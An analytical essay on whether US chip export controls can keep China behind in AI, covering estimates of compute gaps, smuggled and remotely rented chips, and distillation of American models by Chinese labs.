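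Export controls can therefore delay a dangerous capability in China, but they can't keep it out for good. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about all attempts to govern AI by controlling compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model in which developers with little compute eventually catch up with the frontier itself, as long as some progress is shared across the field, though secrecy could slow them considerably.

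Anthropic's case for controls thus depends on the value of a temporary lead. That is why Amodei suggests that AI that helps build better AI could make such a lead permanent. Scaling laws don't show that this will happen.

### What a compute advantage is worth in months

A rough calculation gives the length of the lead that extra compute provides. Suppose two developers have equal know-how, but one has k times as much compute, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g each year. The follower then reaches the leader's current level after log k / log g years.

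*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and Amodei's guess of fourfold efficiency gains is right, the figure is twentyfold.

| Leader's compute advantage | Lag at tenfold growth | Lag at twentyfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 3 months |
| 11 times | 12 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 18 months |

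Halving China's compute would add only three or four months to the lag. That might be valuable if AI is advancing very quickly, but the effect is much smaller than one would expect from talk of a world with one AI power or two.

Anthropic says that tighter controls and measures against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the government tightened access. On these assumptions, that advantage would give a lead of 10 to 12 months, which is at most the low end of that range. For a 24-month lead from compute alone, America would need 100 to 400 times as much compute as China. Otherwise, the rest of the lead would have to come from superior know-how, or from AI speeding up AI research faster in the country with more chips.

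### Do skilled labs simply attract more money?

Even if the best models use the most compute, compute may not be the reason they are best. Investors give money to labs with excellent researchers, and the labs spend it on chips. The researchers' skill would then explain both the large budget and the good model, and a comparison between labs would overstate the effect of compute.

Mertens and colleagues deal with part of this problem by including a term for each developer in their equation, so a company that is always better than its rivals doesn't distort the result. But the term is fixed for the whole period. If OpenAI's methods improved faster than the field's while its budget grew, their estimate of compute's effect would include the improvement.

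Ho describes a related flaw in his own earlier work, which assumed that all labs were equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and could bias the results in either direction. In one case, the true rate of progress might be as little as a ninth of Ho's estimate.

Controlled experiments avoid the problem, because the same researchers train the same design with different amounts of compute and no investor's judgement is involved. These experiments show that more compute makes a model better, but they don't measure how much of the gap between American and Chinese labs comes from compute, because those labs differ in other ways too.

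But which came first may not matter much for export controls, because even a brilliant lab will do worse if it loses access to chips. The objection weakens Chhabra's recommendation less than it weakens his claim that China lags only on compute.

Richer labs can also pay more for skilled researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also credits OpenAI and Google, which both have abundant compute, with many of the field's most notable innovations. It concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't close the whole gap by innovating faster, copying methods or training on the leaders' outputs. It acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

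Chinese developers have said much the same. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint. Anthropic's May paper cites similar complaints from executives at other Chinese companies. These remarks are unlikely to be lobbying, because they give Washington a reason to keep the controls. They deserve more weight than Anthropic's own assertions, although a company that has fallen behind could also use a chip shortage as an excuse.

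### Whether scarcity makes developers more inventive

Controls might also backfire. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that they may be accelerating China's progress by forcing its engineers to become more efficient. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a rebuttal to Amodei, a Chinese AI engineer agrees with him that DeepSeek's success was an expected next step and not a miracle. But the engineer credits it to making the most of existing techniques, and rejects the claim that export controls can decide the race.

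This is probably partly true. A lab with a huge training run at stake has reason to stick to proven methods, while one with few chips may try a risky method that saves compute. But scarcity also limits how many experiments a lab can run and how far it can scale up what it finds, according to a commentary in The Wire China. Startups also have little compute, so they should benefit from the same pressure.

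Another difficulty for the theory is that discoveries can spread to competitors. DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei expected American labs to adopt any they hadn't already discovered. An innovation that doubles everyone's efficiency doesn't change the ratio between American and Chinese effective compute. For scarcity to narrow the gap, Chinese labs would have to keep their discoveries secret or find methods that help small developers more than large ones. The experiments with Transformers suggest that some of the biggest discoveries help large developers more.

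### The 2025 forecast so far

In early December 2026, Amodei's two-year window had a year left. His forecast about American resources looks likely to be right. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected the leading labs to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips.

He has not yet been proved right about AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. In May 2026 Anthropic still said such AI "may be close at hand". The company had recently given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025.

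Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accuses Anthropic of moving its date for transformative AI. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he asks why an essay about 2026 and 2027 turned into a paper about 2028. This seems a little unfair, because Anthropic's paper says the company expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which could mean 2027. Amodei had also allowed for a later date. In early 2025 he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the critical years would be 2026, 2027 or "at the latest, 2030".

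Ding's more serious objection is that general-purpose technologies have taken decades to change economies and armies. If AI does the same, China will have time to develop its own chips, and the controls will do less good and more harm. Amodei partly agrees. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but called such a period "almost irrelevant" because AI was moving so fast. The third premise therefore depends on a short timeline. Someone who expects AI to transform national power in 2040 could accept everything Amodei says about scaling and still reject his policy.

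The forecast about China is the hardest to judge. Amodei thought R1 had benefited from a period in which several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply, because the technique was new and nobody had scaled it up. He expected that period to end quickly. In 2025 he judged V3 to be level with American models 7 to 10 months older. By July 2026 he was warning that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. So the gap hadn't widened as one might have expected from the essay.

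Anthropic blames smuggling, remote access and distillation, and the essay did make its prediction conditional on well-enforced controls. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the ratio of American to Chinese compute had stayed about the same and that this had kept the capability gap steady. That pattern would fit the view that compute decides who leads, but it would fit just as well if American know-how were reaching China at a steady rate.

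A clearer test would need a large change in China's access to compute. If the remote-access rule of November 2026 halved the compute Chinese developers can use, the lag should grow by three or four months once they have trained new models under it, assuming know-how and distillation stay about the same. If it doesn't, Anthropic will find it harder to blame loopholes.

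## How much computing power Chinese developers have

In making its case, Anthropic assumes that Chinese developers are short of compute. They have less than their American rivals, but the gap is smaller than the export controls would suggest, because roughly half of the compute they use comes from smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

Chinese officials publish national totals for AI compute, but these don't show where the chips came from. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to count the chips by source. Like most such estimates, it converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that calculates about as fast as the H200. A chip with half the H100's peak speed counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit can be misleading because it ignores memory and software. For example, an H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e,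 although ChinaTalk thinks it arguably runs finished models better than an H100.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought before the October 2022 controls | 63,000 | 395,000–570,000 for both kinds of legal import |
| Foreign chips bought legally since then | 400,000 | (included above) |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 190,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
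| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident about the legal imports, because Nvidia and its competitor AMD are public companies that report their sales. H20s and a similar AMD chip make up more than half of the legal total.

The table leaves out the H200s that the Trump administration began to allow into China in December 2025, but few of them have arrived. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that US regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If those were all H200s and all arrived, they would add about a third to China's total. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November. One possible reason is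 that Beijing wants its labs to buy from Huawei.

Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of computing power from Chinese chips. Analysts can estimate these numbers fairly well from company reports, but they know less about how the chips perform in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of compute, but warned that the comparison used rated speeds, which the chips may not reach in real use.

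### Smuggled chips

Researchers estimate chip smuggling from the cases that have come to light. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on this figure and ran its own simulation for 2025. News that prosecutors had charged several people connected with the server maker Supermicro raised its median for that year from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

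Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much computing power was smuggled into China. The first starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. It lowers that total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and raises it for smuggling that nobody had noticed, giving a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China that journalists had found by the number of chips each might handle, giving a median of 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

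The export-side result depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

About nine-tenths of the alleged chips come from two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed. If either allegation were wrong, the evidence would be much weaker.

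### SemiAnalysis's larger figure

On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis repeated a claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the power the chips need, so comparing this figure with the other estimates requires a rough conversion. Grunewald says the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as about 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 2 million H100e. This is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all chips in China, legal or not, though SemiAnalysis's count runs well into 2026.

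The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures but an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. That isn't in itself evidence of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues also concede that the customs code covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

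They infer from the average price that many of the machines contain AI chips. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, and the price rose sharply in 2026. They put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026.

The price argument is good, but it doesn't distinguish restricted chips from licensed ones. The 40,000 licensed H200s would fill 5,000 servers of eight chips each, worth about $2 billion at these prices. Even if all $11 billion went on smuggled chips, it would buy only about 620,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for the earlier years gives 1.3 million, well short of 2 million. The rest of the claim depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, and the article promotes that data. The firm gains from a striking number, though it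 would also lose customers if its numbers proved unreliable.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* also found signs of smuggling, on a smaller scale and along one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Differences in record-keeping might explain part of this gap too.

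### Nvidia's denials and the official inquiries

Shortly before the Senate hearing of 3 December, Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed was not diverting chips there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) noted that he appeared to contradict what he had told House members two days earlier.

The first denial could be true even if a million restricted Nvidia chips are in China, since other companies may have sent them there after Nvidia sold them. The second is harder to assess. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the chips by visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. According to Grunewald,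 Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the denial is true, Epoch AI's total of allegedly smuggled chips falls from about 280,000 H100 equivalents to 170,000. Huang is not a reliable source on whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, because the company was a large Nvidia customer and Hendrix reports that senators questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives.

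Official inquiries have established much less than the estimates imply. A plea deal in one case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went there, but they identify only $510 million worth as having arrived. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List of restricted buyers on 23 November, a precaution that doesn't establish guilt. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the committee had only begun to look for the facts.

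There is also physical evidence of smuggling. In October 2026, Nvidia responded to one discovery of smuggled chips by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description relative to the world's compute, since Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips is about 3% of the total. But the same chips would be about a third of the compute inside China.

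### Chips rented abroad

Remote access is probably the largest source of Chinese compute and certainly the least well measured. ChinaTalk added up the known data centre projects, the largest of which was a cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia, then scaled up the total to account for projects it had missed. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, but none would say.

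Other estimates of how much compute China rents remotely vary widely. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks remote access supplies a quarter of China's compute, while ChinaTalk puts the share at more than a third. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper figure is the most that might be possible, and few would consider it a realistic guess. The US government didn't seem to know the amount either, since BIS was still trying to map how much Chinese companies rented in August, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

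ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use this compute for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, since a developer can copy its data to a foreign data centre and do the whole run there. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. One of ChinaTalk's readers mentioned China's limits on sending user data abroad, which may be a bigger obstacle.

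Remote access also makes other evidence harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Those chips might have been in China illegally, or in Malaysia under a rental contract that was lawful at the time.

### How this compares with American compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one by location. If about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by early 2026, the American share would be about 14 million, or about five times the 2.8 million that Chinese developers can use, including rented chips.

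A second ChinaTalk article estimated Chinese companies' compute from how much they would need to train their models and serve their users. It also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, though the author called this method less precise and said it involved a lot of guesswork. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two writers compared their estimates only after finishing. ChinaTalk claims only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten.

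The ratio would be much higher if the controls worked as intended. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States will have 6 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, and that ending smuggling, remote access and H200 sales would raise this to 12 times, close to the 11 times Anthropic cites for tighter controls. For chips made in 2026 alone, IFP projected an American advantage of 21 to 49 times if nobody exported or smuggled any to China. IFP opposes such exports, but Epoch AI's estimates also suggest a very large gap in new production, with Huawei making less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

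The number of chips a developer can gather in one place matters more to it than the national total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which use around 100,000, despite a large overall deficit. It predicts that this will become much harder by 2030, when training a single frontier model might take millions of chips. The largest sites already differ greatly in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

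### What Chinese developers say limits them

Chinese developers mostly say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that only a lack of compute was keeping China's best labs from catching up with their American peers, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). The transcript became public only through a leak in July, so Liang probably wasn't trying to influence Washington. But a founder talking to investors has a reason to blame a lack of chips, which money can fix, rather than rivals' better ideas.

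At the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He added that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Lin had an interest in getting more chips for his team, both from Alibaba's management and from the officials in Beijing who decide which imports to allow. But Alibaba also designs its own AI chips and sells cloud services, so it doesn't gain from customers thinking it is short of compute.

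The gap between labs can be 10 to 100 times even if the national gap is five to seven times, because several Chinese labs share the national total. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to Moonshot and other developers in 2026, cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If that is right, a Chinese lab with a tenth of the country's compute would have a tenth of OpenAI's, a gap at the low end of Lin's range.

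Tang Jie, the founder of the AI developer Zhipu, told the same Beijing conference that the gap with America might be widening, according to *China’s AI hopes hit wall as chip shortage widens gap with America*. Zhipu competes with American models, so the remark did not help promote his company. Self-interest probably explains this statement less well than any of the others, although the statement concerns the size of the gap more than its cause.

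Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, treats such complaints as a sign that the controls are working. Feith is a former Trump administration official who wants them tightened. The complaints suggest that more chips would help, but nearly every AI lab wants more chips, including the American ones. The complaints also aren't independent of one another, because almost everyone who makes them would benefit from a larger supply.

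### What a partial embargo can and can't show

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and remote access gave Chinese developers roughly twice the compute they would otherwise have had. People who think compute matters little often point out that these developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite the export controls, but the small gap may only show that a lot of compute got through.

By the rough calculation given earlier, though, the doubling was worth only three or four months of progress. If Chinese models turn out to be much closer to American ones than you'd expect from the remaining shortage, supporters of the controls can't explain that by leaks alone.

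The remote-access rule of November 2026 could provide a better test, but only if someone can measure its effect on China's computing supply. Current estimates are so uncertain that the supply could halve without anyone being able to tell. ChinaTalk suggests requiring cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers and report how much compute those customers use. Without such figures, a narrow gap in 2027 could mean either that Chinese developers had learned to do without the chips or that they were still getting them.

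## Know-how and how it reaches competitors

Chinese developers that can't get enough chips can still learn from American models by asking them questions and training on the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI want the US government to stop this too, so neither company thinks chip controls are enough.

### What the labs ask for besides chip controls

In his July 2026 statement, which Anthropic published, Amodei asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" as well as limits on chips. He wrote that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, and so partly evade the controls. Chhabra had made a similar argument to the Senate the previous December, and said Chinese labs were also extracting trade secrets. He asked Congress and the administration to consider keeping frontier models from companies headquartered in China.

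OpenAI has made similar complaints. In a February 2026 memo to the House's China committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically, and that accounts linked to them had hidden where their requests came from (both passages are quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted Trump officials to threaten Chinese companies with sanctions.

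OpenAI's other requests concern compute. In a May letter to congressional leaders, its chief global affairs officer called compute "the most critical resource for a nation to determine its own future" (Lehane, 2026). He wanted the government to secure its own supply of chips and data centres to run frontier models, which OpenAI sells. He didn't mention distillation or chip exports to China.

A model's answers are partly a product of the compute used to train it, so a lab could believe that compute explains its whole lead and still object when rivals collect those answers. Worry about distillation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a lab thinks know-how matters a great deal. Chhabra's complaint about trade secrets is better evidence of that belief. A stolen method is valuable only to someone who doesn't already have one as good, so the complaint is hard to reconcile with his claim that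 China lags only on compute.

### Why distillation saves compute

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger model assigned to each possible answer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that it now usually means training a weaker model to predict a stronger model's answers.

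A developer that starts from scratch first trains its model to predict trillions of word fragments of ordinary text. This gives the model general knowledge and takes a great deal of compute. The developer then teaches it to solve hard problems by having it attempt each one many times, checking the results, and adjusting the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeds once in 100 tries and each try takes 10,000 word fragments, it writes about a million fragments for each correct solution.

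A stronger model might succeed half the time. The developer can then get a correct solution after about 20,000 fragments, all generated on the American company's chips, and can reuse it as often as it likes. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for Chinese teams, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The weaker model can also learn what to write at every step from a worked solution, whereas it learns little from a failed attempt.

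Training on the answers is cheap too. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose one developer had all of these exchanges, with an average length of 5,000 word fragments, and a model that uses 40 billion parameters to process each fragment. Training takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, so a single pass through the data would take

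6 × 40 billion × 80 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations.

About 500 H200s could do that in little more than a day. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion fragments would take nearly 200 times as much compute. (Apart from the 16 million exchanges, these figures are illustrative.)

Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that the campaigns therefore strengthen the case for export controls. This looks doubtful given the calculation, since Chinese developers can easily find the few hundred chips needed. The argument is stronger when these developers use Claude to write or grade practice problems, because their own models still have to make all the attempts at solving them, which takes chips. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

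### What distillation can't transfer

Distillation can't copy a whole model. To do that, a thief would need the file containing the model's parameters. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that distillation works only as part of a larger training process, in which it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages. Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

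Distillation can teach particular skills, sometimes with little data. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model further. The researchers warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios said distilled models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he doubted their abilities would hold up over time.

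Amodei thinks distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but can't make them equal or superior. The first half implies that distillation is very valuable. Suppose "a few months" means four, American developers have six times as much compute as Chinese ones, and effective compute grows tenfold a year on both sides. With equal know-how, the compute advantage alone would give a lead of about nine months. To reduce that to four, distillation would have to help Chinese developers as much as nearly tripling their compute. Smuggling and remote access together only about doubled it, so if Amodei is right, distillation may help them more than the two combined.

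The second half is reasonable if a developer only distils, since it can't copy an answer that no model has produced yet. But Chinese developers take different skills from different American models and then do their own further training, so a distilled model could surpass each of its teachers at some tasks. American labs can make distillation harder by delaying a model's release.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, but this didn't delay competitors for long. Five months later, an American lab reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. Zhipu presumably had little chance to distil Mythos itself. It may have learned from commercially available related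 models, but the result also suggests that its engineers can do a good deal on their own.

### How much of China's progress it explains

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens from them, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it made their models cheaper and much quicker to develop.

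The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the strategy. That evidence shows that the companies value American models' outputs, but not how much distillation improved their own models. The dates are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

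They also accuse Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable to the public in June 2026 and K3 came out in July, so Moonshot had less than two months to use the data. That is long enough to improve a model late in its training, but probably not to build most of its abilities.

In a November 2026 Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, a US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have loyalties that might bias their answers. Toner, who has less at stake, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor, though she says that public information doesn't make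 its importance clear. Zhipu's progress in hacking and the timing of Kimi K3 both fit her view better than the official's.

Anthropic says only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that people who don't know about distillation wrongly treat those advances as proof that export controls have failed. The warning is fair, but it also makes the case for controls harder to refute, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese labs fall behind and blame distillation if they keep up.

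Stopping distillation might have less effect than the accusations suggest. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers. Developers can also learn from these, and American labs can't prevent that by closing accounts.

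### Protecting algorithmic secrets

A competitor that distills a model learns what it can do, but much less about how its developer built it. Toner calls private insights into how to design and train models "algorithmic secrets." These may be only a sentence long. Researchers carry them to new employers in their heads, and hackers can find them in a company's messages, as one did at OpenAI in 2023.

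Thieves have taken other kinds of know-how. In January 2026 a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American labs.

Toner suggested that Congress consider removing legal barriers that may discourage labs from vetting and monitoring their staff. She also wanted the Justice Department to assure labs that they can share information about attacks without breaking antitrust law. But she warned against measures aimed only at distillation, because they might hinder ordinary customers or distract from other threats. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert worries that people will come to associate distillation, a standard research technique, with crime.

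The law gives the labs only limited help against distillation. Chinese companies that distil Claude or GPT to build competing products break the labs' terms of service, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that trade secret law covers the practice. Semafor reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that stopping distillation is ultimately a technical question. Anthropic's experience suggests that the technical problem is hard. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

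### Three readings of support for chip controls

A lab might support chip controls because it thinks compute is the main source of its lead. Amodei seemed to take this view in his July statement, where he called restricting chips the "most efficient and direct" way to stop authoritarian governments from building the most powerful models, and treated distillation mainly as a way around the restrictions.

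Or a lab might think its lead comes mostly from know-how, but that know-how leaks so quickly that compute is the only thing the government can withhold. Chhabra's description of chips as the most significant *controllable* factor fits this view well, as does the difficulty of stopping distillation and keeping algorithmic secrets.

The position might also serve the lab's business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. Brockman described chips and data centres as OpenAI's "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. A company with that advantage benefits if its rivals can't buy the same chips.

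Export controls alone can't show whether the lead comes mostly from compute or know-how, because by the earlier calculation, halving a developer's compute sets it back three or four months in either case. A better test would be to give a Chinese lab as much compute as a leading American one and prevent it from copying American methods or outputs. The Chinese lab should catch up fairly soon if compute is the main source of the lead, and stay behind if know-how is.

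The restrictions of late 2026 may be a rough substitute for that experiment, which nobody is going to run. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.AI's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot may go 12 months or longer between major models instead of about six. We can't learn much from these delays alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their rules on using outputs to train other models.

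Seeing which Chinese labs fall furthest behind would be more informative. ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models on chips in Southeast Asia, and both have a lot of their own data, so if they fall furthest behind, lost compute is the likelier cause. If independent labs such as Moonshot do, losing the outputs of American models becomes a better explanation, although those labs also have less money for chips.

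None of this would reveal a lab's motives. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies isn't a clear test of them either, because it loses the company sales but also makes Claude harder for competitors to distil.

Security spending is another possible test, since a lab that considers know-how its main advantage should be willing to pay to protect it. Toner cites a 2024 RAND analysis that found many ways frontier labs could immediately improve their security. This is some evidence that the labs valued their secrets less than their appeals to Washington imply. It isn't strong, because a company bears only part of the harm when a rival country steals its methods.

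### When the government restricted the models themselves

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's own models, Mythos and Fable, under its powers over technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reports that this essentially forced both models offline. Fable was a version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic had released it to the public that same week. Amazon had warned the government that there might be a way to bypass the safeguards.

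Anthropic disputed the seriousness of Amazon's findings, and Anthropic's technical experts met with officials. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked the department what analysis it had done and whether other AI companies should expect similar treatment. OpenAI also had a model with powerful hacking abilities.

In July OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter also supported distillation, which surprised Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, though he thought it reasonable to worry about such restrictions after what had happened to Fable. Five months earlier, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of free-riding. OpenAI can consistently approve of distillation and object to its unauthorised use, but a lab that considered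 distillation the main threat to its lead would probably have hesitated to sign.

Anthropic's response mostly fits its position on chips. It wants to keep chips from China, and Chhabra had asked for similar limits on Chinese companies' access to models. The June order went much further, taking the models away from American and allied customers too. The equivalent for chips would be to stop Nvidia from selling to anyone. Anthropic had shown that it would accept narrower limits by choosing to restrict Mythos in April and by withdrawing a South Korean telecommunications company's access after the administration became concerned.

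Anthropic objected that the evidence against its product was weak, but this is in some tension with its support for chip controls. Nvidia could object to those controls in the same way, since they also rest on uncertain predictions about what a foreign government might do. If Anthropic wants Washington to restrict chips based on such predictions, it should accept a similar standard of proof for Claude. Taking Fable offline also presumably made it harder for Chinese labs to distil, which Anthropic says it wants.

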